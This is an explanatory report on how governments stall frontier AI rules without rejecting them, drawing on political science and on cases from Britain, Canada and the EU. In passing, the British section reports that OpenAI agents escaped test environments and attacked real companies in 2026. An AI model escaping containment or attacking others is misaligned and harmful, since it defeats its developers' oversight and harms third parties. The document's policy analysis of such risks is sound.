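# How governments delay or hollow out frontier AI regulation without formally rejecting it

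## What it means to delay or hollow out a rule

Frontier AI regulation is the set of rules that governments make or consider for the most capable general-purpose AI models. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models. The rules address the most serious risks: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and systems that escape their developers' control. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's study of the field up to June 2026, finds the same four duties in all nine texts it compares. These texts include US state bills, the European Union's code of practice and a proposal by Anthropic. Under each of them, developers must adopt a written safety framework, publish it (with redactions if necessary), assess the risks of their models, and act to reduce the risks they find.

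Agreement on what a rule should contain does not settle whether any company has to follow it. A government that would rather not regulate seldom has to say so. It can promise a bill and not introduce it, pass a law and postpone its start date, or set up an office and leave it short of engineers. A government may also do these things for good reasons, or because it could manage nothing better, and the cases look much alike from outside. Judging a government's record therefore requires a way to tell that a rule has stalled and a separate way to find out why.

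### From promise to use

A rule passes through nine steps before it changes what a company does. The order varies. A government may fund an office before it has a law, and an executive order (a directive from the US president to federal agencies) needs no vote. A gap at any step can make the rule ineffective, and most gaps leave evidence that outsiders can look for.

| Step | What has to happen | Sign that it has stalled |
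|---|---|---|
| Promise | The government commits itself in public to a rule | The promise recurs year after year with no draft text and no date |
| Introduction | A minister or legislator lays a bill before the legislature | The session ends without a bill, or a consultation closes and no reply follows |
| Passage | The legislature votes the bill into law | The bill sits in committee without a hearing, or lapses with the session |
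| Commencement | The provisions begin to bind | The start date moves, or the law leaves the date to a minister who names none |
| Detailed standards | Officials or standards bodies write down what compliance means in practice | The deadline for the standard passes and nothing appears |
| Budget | The legislature gives the overseer money | The sum falls well short of the government's own estimate of the cost |
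| Staff | The overseer hires people who can do the work | Technical posts stay empty, or the body has no permanent head |
| Powers | The law lets the overseer demand documents, test models and impose penalties | The overseer depends on the consent of the companies it examines |
| Use of the powers | The overseer opens inquiries, issues orders, fines | Credible reports of breaches pile up and no inquiry follows |

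Pollex and Lenschow (2019) argue in *Many faces of dismantling* that anyone tracking EU environmental law should keep watching after a law passes, because its impact can still change through non-legislative acts, the technical measures officials use to fill in a statute. Lenschow et al. (2020) similarly recommend examining implementing measures and patterns of enforcement to catch subtler shifts. This advice suits AI law well, because a duty to "assess risks" means little until someone specifies which tests count.

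The signs in the table are only reasons to look further. If an overseer has never fined anyone, it may be idle, the industry may be obeying the rules, or the overseer may be settling its cases in private.

Three public bodies matter to most of what follows, and only the first, the EU AI Office, is a regulator. It is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models (the EU's legal term for models usable for many tasks). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government but cannot compel companies to hand them over. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the standards agency NIST and evaluates models under agreements with the companies.

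### Delay, hollowing out and formal rejection

Delay means putting off a promised or enacted rule while still claiming to support it. Hollowing out means keeping a rule or an oversight body in name while removing the scope, powers, money or staff that would give it effect, or leaving it unused. Formal rejection is an open decision not to regulate, such as a veto, a lost vote or a repeal.

Judging whether a government has delayed or hollowed out a rule requires a baseline. The fair one is what the government promised or the legislature enacted, not what campaigners hoped for, because every statute is narrower than somebody wished. Losing a clause in committee does not by itself make a law hollow. By this standard, AISI is not a hollowed-out regulator, since nobody ever gave it powers that it could lose. It is a case of delay if ministers promised it powers and then put them off.

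President Trump's repeal of executive order 14110 is a clear American example of formal rejection. President Biden signed the order in October 2023, and CSIS treats it as the epitome of his administration's approach to AI risk. It required developers of the largest models to tell the federal government about their training runs and share their safety test results. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another order, which told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal, so the administration's position was explicit and didn't have to be inferred from a missed deadline or an empty post. Governor Newsom's veto of California's SB 1047 in September 2024 was also an open rejection.

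Even in this clear case of rejection, the AI Safety Institute survived the revocation of Biden's order. The Commerce Department had set up the institute after the order, and it continues under a new name, CAISI. A president can evidently reject a rule openly and decide later, more quietly, what happens to the institutions created around it.

### Four ideas from political science

Political scientists have studied the quiet failure of policies since about 1960, mostly in fields far from AI: business regulation, small-town politics, health insurance, environmental law.

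*Symbols and Political Quiescence* (Edelman, 1960) tries to specify the conditions that accompany quiescence, the absence of protest, when governments regulate business. Edelman studies quiescence because it can be observed. He objects that writers on politics often explain one group's success by its opponents' apathy, a state of mind that nobody can observe. He distinguishes two things that people may want from a policy. One is resources, meaning goods or the freedom to act. The other is a symbol that someone has suppressed what threatens them. A statute can give a worried public its symbol, after which the public goes quiet, while the companies keep the resources. A government that opened an AI safety institute to wide applause but gave it no authority over any company would fit the idea, if the applause ended the demand for a law.

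The idea is easy to misuse. Econlib's *A must read* (2010), a blog post by an admirer of Edelman, described Elizabeth Warren as a source of "symbolic reassurance" while she was setting up the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau later made financial companies pay their customers billions of dollars. A new office may look symbolic when it opens, but only the later steps, from budget to use, can show whether it was.

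*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) examines how issues are kept from reaching the legislature. It defines non-decision-making as "limiting the scope of actual decision-making to 'safe' issues" by shaping a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. In its example, drawn from a study of a small American town, school administrators kept real grievances to themselves because they knew that the dominant rural values, the custom of unanimous votes and the lack of professionals among the town's leaders would all work against them. An official who never drafts a licensing scheme for AI developers because everyone in the ministry knows it would fail takes part in the same kind of non-decision.

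Bachrach and Baratz's concept of a "non-decision" applies to proposals that drop out before anyone promises to act on them. It does not cover a promised AI bill that ministers keep postponing, because they explicitly separate the concept from "deciding not to act or deciding not to decide". Such a bill is already an issue, and ministers who leave it out of this year's programme have made a decision. Bachrach and Baratz also adopt the political theorist Carl Friedrich's "rule of anticipated reactions", under which a president who sends Congress only the bills it will like shows no power over Congress when they pass. CSIS reports that the American state bills on frontier AI that became law were the modest ones, close to what the industry already did, while the most burdensome failed. A count of enacted laws may therefore partly measure what their sponsors thought they could get passed.

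Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, uses "drift" to mean a change in the operation or effect of a policy without any significant change in its structure. This usually happens because circumstances change and the policy is not updated. His main example is ERISA, a 1974 American law on workplace benefits. A clause that was hardly noticed at the time freed health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly, and employers rushed to adopt such plans. The clause increasingly thwarted states' efforts to extend health coverage to people who had lost it, and employers only had to block revisions to keep it in place. A frontier AI law would drift in a similar way if it covered only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, and developers then learned to get the same dangerous capabilities from less.

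Hacker also predicts where drift will occur. He argues that the outcome depends largely on how hard it is to change the law formally and how hard it is to alter the existing policy from within. When both are hard, opponents will let the policy drift. If formal change is hard but the people who run the policy have wide discretion, the likely result is "conversion", in which the policy stays in place but serves other ends. If new legislation is possible but the old policy is hard to alter from within, opponents add a rival scheme on top of it, which Hacker calls "layering". When both are easy, they openly revise or repeal the policy. Executive order 14110 fits this rather well, because a single signature could end it and it had existed for less than fifteen months, which left little time to gather defenders. A statute with public support is harder to repeal, so on Hacker's account its opponents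 should prefer quieter means.

He grants that drift is sometimes wholly inadvertent, and that one should not assume a programme ought to adjust to every new risk. He reserves the charge of deliberate obstruction for cases where someone pressed for an update and someone else blocked it.

The last of the four ideas is about politicians who set out to cut policies. *Dismantling Public Policy* (2012), edited by Bauer, Jordan, Green-Pedersen and Héritier, groups its case studies by the strategy behind the cuts, using a scheme from Bauer and Knill. In *Policy dismantling at EU level*, Gravey and Jordan distinguish the strategies by whether politicians actively decided to dismantle a policy and whether they wanted anyone to notice.

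| Type | Active decision to cut? | Visible? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| By default | No | No | Lawmakers leave a cash benefit at its old figure while prices rise |
| By moving the arena | Yes | No | A national government hands a policy to the regions with less money to run it |
| By symbolic action | No | Yes | A minister announces a bonfire of red tape and repeals nothing |
| Openly ("active") | Yes | Yes | President Trump revokes executive order 14110 |

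Real cases move between these types. Two chapter titles in *Dismantling public policy*, on child benefits in Spain and water policy in Britain, describe a shift from one type to another, followed by a question mark. The two literatures also use the word "symbolic" for nearly opposite things. Edelman applies it to regulation that has no real effect, while Bauer and Knill apply it to deregulation that has none.

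Gravey and Jordan needed to distinguish symbolic promises to cut regulation from sincere attempts that failed, since both leave the law unchanged. Anyone studying stalled AI rules faces the same problem. Gravey and Jordan counted the concrete steps that followed the announcement. A government that commissions a report on red tape is near the symbolic end of their scale. It moves towards the active end if it gets the report onto the agenda of the EU's Council of ministers and then into agreed conclusions.

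In 1992, Britain, which then held the Council presidency, asked the European Commission for a list of EU measures to drop. The Commission listed 20 proposals that were not yet law and made vague promises to update existing laws. Dissatisfied, Britain drew up its own list of 37 existing directives and regulations and 34 proposals, and the next year it produced a joint list with France. Gravey and Jordan, drawing on documents and 17 interviews covering 1992 to 2016, conclude that the early attempts to cut EU environmental law were largely symbolic, and that later ones failed because their backers could not build a coalition.

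The scale works equally well in reverse, for promises to regulate. A minister who publishes a draft AI bill, finds parliamentary time for it and loses the vote has tried to keep the promise, while one who announces the bill four years in a row and publishes nothing has made no visible attempt.

### Strategy, incapacity or sequencing

A stalled rule has three possible explanations. The first is strategy, where someone with influence does not want the rule to have real effect and prefers delay or neglect because openly rejecting it would be too damaging. The second is incapacity, where the government intends to act but lacks the money, engineers, legislative time or votes. The third is deliberate sequencing, where the government holds the rule back for a reason it is ready to defend in public, for example that companies cannot comply with a duty until a standard specifies how.

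Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, make a strong case that the United States lacks the capacity to regulate AI well. They argue that recent AI proposals presuppose a coherent regulatory regime under a public body with deep technical and legal capacity, which the country does not have. They trace this gap through decades of partial fixes. For example, when Congress wrote principles of fair data use into the Privacy Act of 1974, it applied them to federal agencies but not to companies. This history is persuasive on why officials cannot do much today, but it is less useful for ruling out strategy as a cause. Lawmakers of both parties chose to deregulate one industry after another, and later lawmakers passed narrow privacy laws because they thought a comprehensive one too regulatory. An agency's incapacity today may result from a legislature's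 decision not to fund it a decade ago.

All three explanations predict the stall, so observing it gives little reason to prefer any of them. The useful evidence is whatever would be more likely under one explanation than under the others.

Internal documents come closest to showing why a government delayed or weakened a rule, because minutes and emails from the time record a reason before anyone had to defend it in public. They tend to become public late, through a court case, an inquiry or a leak, and many never do.

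It is usually easier to learn who asked for the delay. The delay is more likely to be strategic if the companies asked for it and the overseer's own technical staff objected, and less likely if the staff asked for it because the standard was not ready. A request from industry is weak evidence on its own, since a company that says it cannot comply without a standard may be both self-interested and right.

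Budget papers can show whether anyone requested money and who refused it. If an office asks for fifty specialists and the finance ministry pays for only ten, the office isn't to blame for the shortage, and the question is why the ministry refused the rest. An office that never asked has a weaker claim that it lacked capacity. If the money arrived but the posts stayed empty because AI companies pay several times as much, incapacity is the most natural explanation.

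If the delay is sequencing, the rule should start on the new date with the missing piece in place. A second postponement, especially for a different reason, is evidence against sequencing, but it fits incapacity as well as strategy. Even a kept date can mislead if the rule that starts requires much less than the one the government postponed.

These tests may also give different results for different people. A finance ministry can act strategically toward an office that is only overwhelmed, while the minister between them sincerely believes in waiting for the standard.

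Bachrach and Baratz met the objection that this kind of research requires mind-reading. They replied that courts infer intent from behaviour, and that political scientists can do so too, but only if they observe the situation in detail. Debnam (1975) objected in *Nondecisions and Power* that the concept of a non-decision fails to separate what someone brings about by covert control from what follows from a general bias in the system. His objection also applies to AI regulation. A legislature that is slow with every technical bill will be slow with an AI bill, and the companies that gain from the delay may not have caused it.

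An outcome alone does not prove whether anyone intended it, even if it suits the industry perfectly. Critics who allege a plan should be able to say whose plan it was, and officials who blame a lack of money should be able to show that they asked for funding and were refused.

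## Bills promised but not passed in Britain and Canada

Before winning power in July 2024, Britain's Labour Party promised a law on the most capable AI models. By 2 December 2026 it had not introduced one, though it had changed prime ministers, abolished the department responsible for the subject and given several different reasons for waiting. The promise did not fail through a vote or veto, so explaining its failure means examining those reasons in order.

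### The short bill

*King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) quotes Labour's 2024 manifesto, which promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The King's Speech of July 2024, in which the monarch read out the government's plans for the coming session of Parliament, was more tentative, promising that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models.

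Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had a fairly definite bill in mind. According to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*, he would put the voluntary codes that then governed frontier AI "on a statutory footing" and require the companies to release their safety data. Tech Monitor described the plan as a narrow bill on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which would have made companies submit their models to AISI for testing. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had already agreed in November 2023 to let governments test frontier models before deployment. The bill would have made this a legal requirement. In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate within the next year.

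The first sign of delay came in February 2025, when unnamed Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers would not publish the bill before the summer because they wanted to please the Trump administration. That month Vice President JD Vance attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" at a summit in Paris, and Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's pledge on AI. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons committee on technology, said her committee had asked the science minister whether the bill had not appeared because of criticism from Vance and Elon Musk.

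In June 2025 the Guardian reported a longer delay, of at least a year. Kyle now wanted a more comprehensive bill covering copyright as well as safety, which would have to wait for the next session of Parliament. A government source told the newspaper that ministers could use the larger bill as a "vehicle" to settle the copyright question. Tech Monitor, relaying the story, said ministers had delayed the short bill to stay in line with the United States and to avoid rules that might deter AI companies from expanding in Britain.

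The American explanation therefore rests on anonymous briefings to one newspaper. The briefings came four months apart and agree with each other, which makes them somewhat more credible, but no minute or email has emerged to confirm them. Ministers publicly cited the need for a fuller bill, but did little to prepare one. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* reported in September 2025 that the government had not even published a consultation, which needs no parliamentary time and commits a minister to nothing. On Gravey and Jordan's scale of concrete steps, the British promise had hardly moved in fourteen months. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), by a contributor friendly to the government, attributed the lack of progress to "competing priorities".

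### How the wider bill disappeared

The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, listed 37 bills. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a law firm's review of the month, found no plan among them to regulate AI further. The one measure aimed at new AI products would loosen rules. The Regulating for Growth Bill would give a statutory basis to regulatory "sandboxes", in which a regulator relaxes existing rules for a limited time so that a business can try out a new product under real conditions. Sandboxes are compatible with strict rules for frontier developers, and many countries that regulate heavily also run them.

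A crowded timetable explains only part of this, because officials could evidently draft law on AI, and Parliament could pass it, when ministers made it a priority. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law two weeks before the speech. It creates offences of making or supplying tools designed to generate child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images, and it lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to cover AI services such as chatbots. Creating a fake intimate image of an adult was already an offence. The government had thus acted on the deepfake half of the manifesto sentence but not the other half.

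The copyright question, one reason for widening the bill, was still unsettled. The government said in 2026 that it "no longer has a preferred option" on whether AI companies may train on protected work, and that it would change the law only once it was confident of the result.

Widening a bill postpones a decision because the combined bill cannot be ready before its slowest part. The testing duty concerned a handful of companies, most of which had accepted it in principle. Copyright set the AI industry against musicians, writers and film-makers, with Elton John and Paul McCartney among the campaigners. Once ministers had put both in one bill, the testing duty had to wait for the unrelated copyright dispute to be settled. A larger bill also makes the next delay easier to defend, since it does need more work.

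Ministers had one respectable reason to combine AI regulation and copyright in a single bill. Copyright had already dominated the last stages of a separate data bill, as the Lords and Commons sent it back and forth. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes that dispute as the last significant development in British AI law before September 2026. Peers could have attached the same amendments to a short AI bill, so Kyle may have judged that he would have to fight about copyright anyway. That would justify a combined bill, but it does not explain why there was still no bill a year later.

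By the time Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister in July 2026, the plan for compulsory tests before release had lapsed, and the new session had no bill to carry it. Regulation had been a manifesto commitment, but in August Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Reuters that if it came to look like the right "mechanism and lever", then "of course, we will look at it". ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation*, which relayed the interview, added that he thought public safety mattered more than "obsessing only with the mechanism".

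### The end of the technology department

In his first days in office, Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had created in 2023. According to *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026), AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. Online safety and telecoms went to the culture department, and science went to an enlarged business department. The official reason was that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and belong inside the departments that can use them. Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce at the centre of government and gave Narayan a seat at cabinet meetings.

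Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the abolition "a big mistake" in Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimates that a new department initially costs £15 million or more, and that the loss in productivity is larger. People in the industry guessed that the upheaval would cause a six-month delay. Ian Hogarth, the chair of AISI, warned that civil servants leave when ministers reorganise at random.

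DSIT's own record weakens the complaint. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) quotes Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, who listed low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress on important policies among the department's faults. DSIT had also had two years to publish an AI bill. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* sets out the argument that science and technology may get more money under a senior minister in a larger department.

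The abolition came ten weeks after the May 2026 programme, so it cannot explain why that programme lacked an AI bill, but it could well delay the next one. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet assigns AI strategy and AISI but names no department for AI legislation, while Verdict places AI regulation in the business department. Narayan holds posts in both. Ministers have to agree which officials will run a bill, and those officials have to settle into their jobs, before anyone can instruct lawyers to draft it.

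### Why Narayan saw no need for a bill

Pressure for legislation grew in the late summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked real companies. At the Labour conference that autumn, Narayan said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan argued Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, AI that would surpass human abilities. He said the country lacked the power supply and data centres to build such a system, and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

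John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may lawfully train a model on its own material or on material it has licensed. The real obstacle is that rights to very large datasets are expensive and difficult to obtain. Training on unlicensed work can infringe copyright, but this is unlikely to be a crime and would normally lead to a lawsuit by the owners. Gregor Schmid, of the law firm Taylor Wessing, pointed to the closest test so far, the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

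Getty's difficulty exposes a larger weakness in Narayan's argument. If he were right about the law, companies would train their models in other countries, as they mostly do already, and offer them to British users. Copyright law would not require them to test those models for dangerous abilities, report incidents or give AISI access. The 2024 bill covered models that people in Britain use, wherever they were built, and a shortage of British data centres would not protect those people.

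On 12 October Narayan took a more open position. In Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", without saying what would make it necessary. He argued that institutions matter as much as laws, citing the factories of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect child workers, but they achieved little until it created four factory inspectors in 1833. The history supports his point about enforcement, but the inspectors had an Act to enforce, while AISI has none and works by agreement with the companies.

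That day the government also said it would explore changes to a bill already before Parliament. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and its wider regime might cover the risk that autonomous systems evade human oversight, and ministers would look at how to identify and report near misses. Amending an existing bill is quicker than starting a new one, but this bill puts duties on providers of essential services such as hospitals, energy and water, and on the data centres and IT firms that serve them. Although it would help a hospital withstand an AI-assisted attack, it was not written for the companies that train AI models. Burnham later acknowledged that it does not fully address the wider problems of AI.

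Backbenchers and committees made their own proposals. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a private member's bill to prohibit superintelligence, with a second reading due on 13 November. Such bills rarely become law without government support, which this one lacked. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for comprehensive legislation in September, and the government's reply of 20 November stressed the role of existing specialist regulators. In November a Commons committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards and asked for a bill in the next session, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The MPs want a new regulator, separate from AISI, with power to pause dangerous training and stop a release. If the present session lasts about a year, a bill on their timetable would come no earlier than the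 spring of 2027.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham gave his own answer on 30 November 2026 before the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister. He spoke a few days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and had a new letter from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI abilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

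10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives the four guardrails on which Burnham wants countries to agree:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science, medicine and the public, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

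Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. He hopes the group of G20 countries will adopt the guardrails in a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds the G20 presidency. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* gives the Manchester summit's dates as 27 and 28 November 2027.

MPs asked Prime Minister Burnham whether he would bring in an AI bill. He indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). As of 2 December the government had announced no AI bill and no timetable for one. Burnham also conceded that the world could not wait until the summit to act, which is hard to reconcile with leaving domestic law until after it. The Commons committee had already said in its report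 that pursuing an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

An international forum gives a government a date, a host city and visible work to do, but it also lets other countries block the decision. The G20 normally works by consensus, and its leaders' declarations are not legally binding. Even after a complete success in Manchester, Britain would still need a statute before it could compel a company to do anything. The United States' agreement matters most because the leading developers are there. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's warning with President Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

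Waiting for an ally, as ministers reportedly did in 2025, is a less visible way to postpone a decision because it sets no date. The British bill could move when Washington's position allowed it, and neither Parliament nor voters could hold Washington to a deadline. If the ally never legislates, the delay can continue indefinitely without a British minister having to reject the bill.

The delay does not look like deliberate sequencing, because British ministers kept changing their reason for waiting. They first cited a fuller bill that would also cover copyright, then said no legislation was needed, then said international principles came first. Inability to legislate is also a doubtful explanation, since Parliament did pass measures on deepfakes. Most likely, ministers chose in 2025 not to annoy Washington, and afterwards the bill had no powerful sponsor. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham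 actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI was "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office. That would explain why the bill drifted in summer 2026 even if nobody planned to kill it. His statement in November was a real change of attitude, but it did not resolve the question of domestic legislation.

### The case for waiting

The case for delay is stronger than the ministers' shifting explanations suggest. Most frontier developers are American, and Britain is a medium-sized market that they could serve late or not at all. Narayan called it "really, really unique" that Britain could examine frontier models before release, and said only the United States could do the same. Companies grant that access voluntarily, and a minister could reasonably fear losing it in a dispute over legislation. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the computer scientist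 Dame Wendy Hall told MPs that British universities and businesses are "very constrained" to work with the United States, which she described as "totally against any regulation".

This argument is weakest against the short bill that ministers actually had, which would have required companies to do what nine of them had already promised. If a company would stop cooperating because its promise became enforceable, the promise was less secure than the government believed, and that is a reason to want a law.

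Uncertainty is a better argument for delay. A government gains by waiting if it is likely to learn something that would change the rule and little goes wrong in the meantime. In this case, the government did learn something. The 2024 plan centred on testing language models before their release. In the incidents of summer 2026, agents broke out of test environments inside the companies, so the danger came before any release. The Commons committee now wants safeguards to apply while developers are still building a system. If Parliament had passed the short bill in 2024, ministers might have spent 2026 defending a law that applied too late in development.

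But Parliament can write a duty into a statute and leave the thresholds and test methods to regulations, which are easier to change. Some rules also produce the knowledge the government is waiting for. Officials would have learned more by 2026 from a duty to hand over models and report incidents than they could from voluntary disclosures. Businesses still faced uncertainty without a bill. GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance* criticises a system in which firms in grey areas had to ask a regulator for an opinion case by case.

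Ministers who cite uncertainty as a reason to wait should also be able to say what finding would make them act, and "wherever necessary" does not identify one.

### How much changed in 866 days

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the technology changes. One rough way to quantify this is with a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It calls this the model's time horizon.

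The King's Speech first promised legislation on 17 July 2024. Britain was still waiting for a bill when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee 866 days later, on 30 November 2026. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that the time horizon of leading models, meaning the longest task they could complete half the time, had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, it would have doubled 9.7 times between the speech and the hearing, growing about 850-fold.

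The answer depends heavily on the doubling time, and METR gives different values for different starting years.

| Models included | Doubling time | Doublings in 866 days | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 4.4 | about 21-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.6 | about 98-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 9.7 | about 850-fold |

All three figures are extrapolations, because METR published the estimates in January 2026 and the period runs to the end of November. In March METR corrected its method, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The largest figure, 850 times the horizon of GPT-4, a model from 2023, cannot be checked directly. GPT-4's horizon was about three and a half minutes, so the figure implies a horizon of about 50 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks.

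Two Anthropic models allow a partial check over a shorter period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in the spring of 2026. That is at least four doublings in about thirteen months, or one every hundred days or less, which favours the faster end of the table. The horizon does not directly measure danger, however. A model that can handle longer programming tasks may still fail at them half the time, and it may not be proportionately better at designing a weapon or escaping control.

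These numbers support arguments both for and against waiting. A rule closely fitted to the models of July 2024 would have become outdated at any of the three rates. But the 362 days between Burnham's statement and the opening of the Manchester summit are also long enough for four more doublings at the fast rate and nearly two at the slow one.

### Canada's lapsed bill

Canada's government got further than Britain's, but its bill did not pass either. In June 2022 it introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. The Act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but it left that term to be defined in later regulations. After critics objected to the vagueness, the minister proposed amendments in 2023 that listed the kinds of system covered and added duties for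 general-purpose AI. A Commons committee was still working on C-27 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and all government bills that had not passed, including C-27.

Bill C-27 lapsed when Trudeau prorogued Parliament because of a crisis in his own party, so AI lobbying is not needed to explain the timing. But that crisis does not explain why the bill had still not passed after two and a half years. Its AI provisions were tied to a contested privacy reform, much as the British testing duty was later tied to copyright.

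Mark Carney's government could have reintroduced the lapsed bill after winning the election of April 2025. Instead, Evan Solomon, whom it appointed as Canada's first minister for AI, said that he would not bring the Act back as a whole and that Canada should put less weight on regulation and more on economic benefit. By the end of 2025 the country had a voluntary code for developers of generative AI, dating from 2023, and an AI safety institute that opened in November 2024, but no general AI statute. Because the bill had lapsed through prorogation, ministers never had to withdraw it or defeat it in a vote. Canadians could still read its text, see which clauses drew objections and compare any successor with it. The British government never published a draft of its own bill, so nobody outside it can say exactly what it gave up.

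## Postponed start dates and unfinished standards in the European Union

The European Union passed the kind of law that Britain promised and Canada let lapse. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to begin in stages over the next three years. On 27 July 2026, six days before the largest group of duties was due to start, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses to December 2027 and August 2028. The official reason was that the technical standards and national authorities needed for those duties were not ready. The dates for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier AI, did not change.

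### What the high-risk duties depend on

The Act has largely separate rules for general-purpose models, regardless of how people use them, and for high-risk uses, regardless of the underlying model. Some high-risk systems are stand-alone products for sensitive purposes, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps the police. Others are safety components of goods that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts.

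Under the EU's AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies do not have to follow these standards, but once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the law. Without a standard, a company that makes software for screening job applicants has to decide for itself what level of accuracy is appropriate, and an inspector may later disagree.

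The Act also requires every member state to have two kinds of public authority, which Marcelin (2026) describes in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. A notifying authority approves the testing firms, known as notified bodies, that examine some products before sale. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on sale and can demand documents and impose fines. *Article 70*, which the European Commission reproduces online, requires states to give these authorities enough money, equipment and permanent staff.

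A delay in one part of the system can block another. Providers of most stand-alone systems assess their own products, but providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do so only if they apply harmonised standards or an official substitute. Otherwise they need a notified body. When standards are late, these providers therefore have to use a notified body, but few are available because national authorities are late too.

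### How late the standards were

In May 2023, before the Act had passed, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to deliver the standards for high-risk AI systems by 30 April 2025. They missed the deadline. On 4 July 2025 a reporter told Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, that the standards would not be final until the summer of 2026. Regnier replied that they "will be ready when they will be ready" and that he had no exact timeline, according to the transcript in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025).

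Even the summer of 2026 was too early to expect finished standards. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a note by the law firm White & Case, described many of the standards, guidelines and assessment procedures as still in development after the Omnibus took effect. By then the standards were fifteen months behind the Commission's original date.

The Commission was also late with its own work. The Act required it to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, another law firm's note, shows that they were still a draft in late July. Regnier could fairly point out that the Commission does not write the standards, but Article 41 of the Act lets it issue "common specifications" with the same legal effect when the standards bodies miss a deadline. The Omnibus lists these specifications among the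 things that were late. The Commission might answer that drafting them would have taken much the same experts and nearly as long, but having the option makes it harder to treat the missing standards as outside its control.

### How many governments had named their authorities

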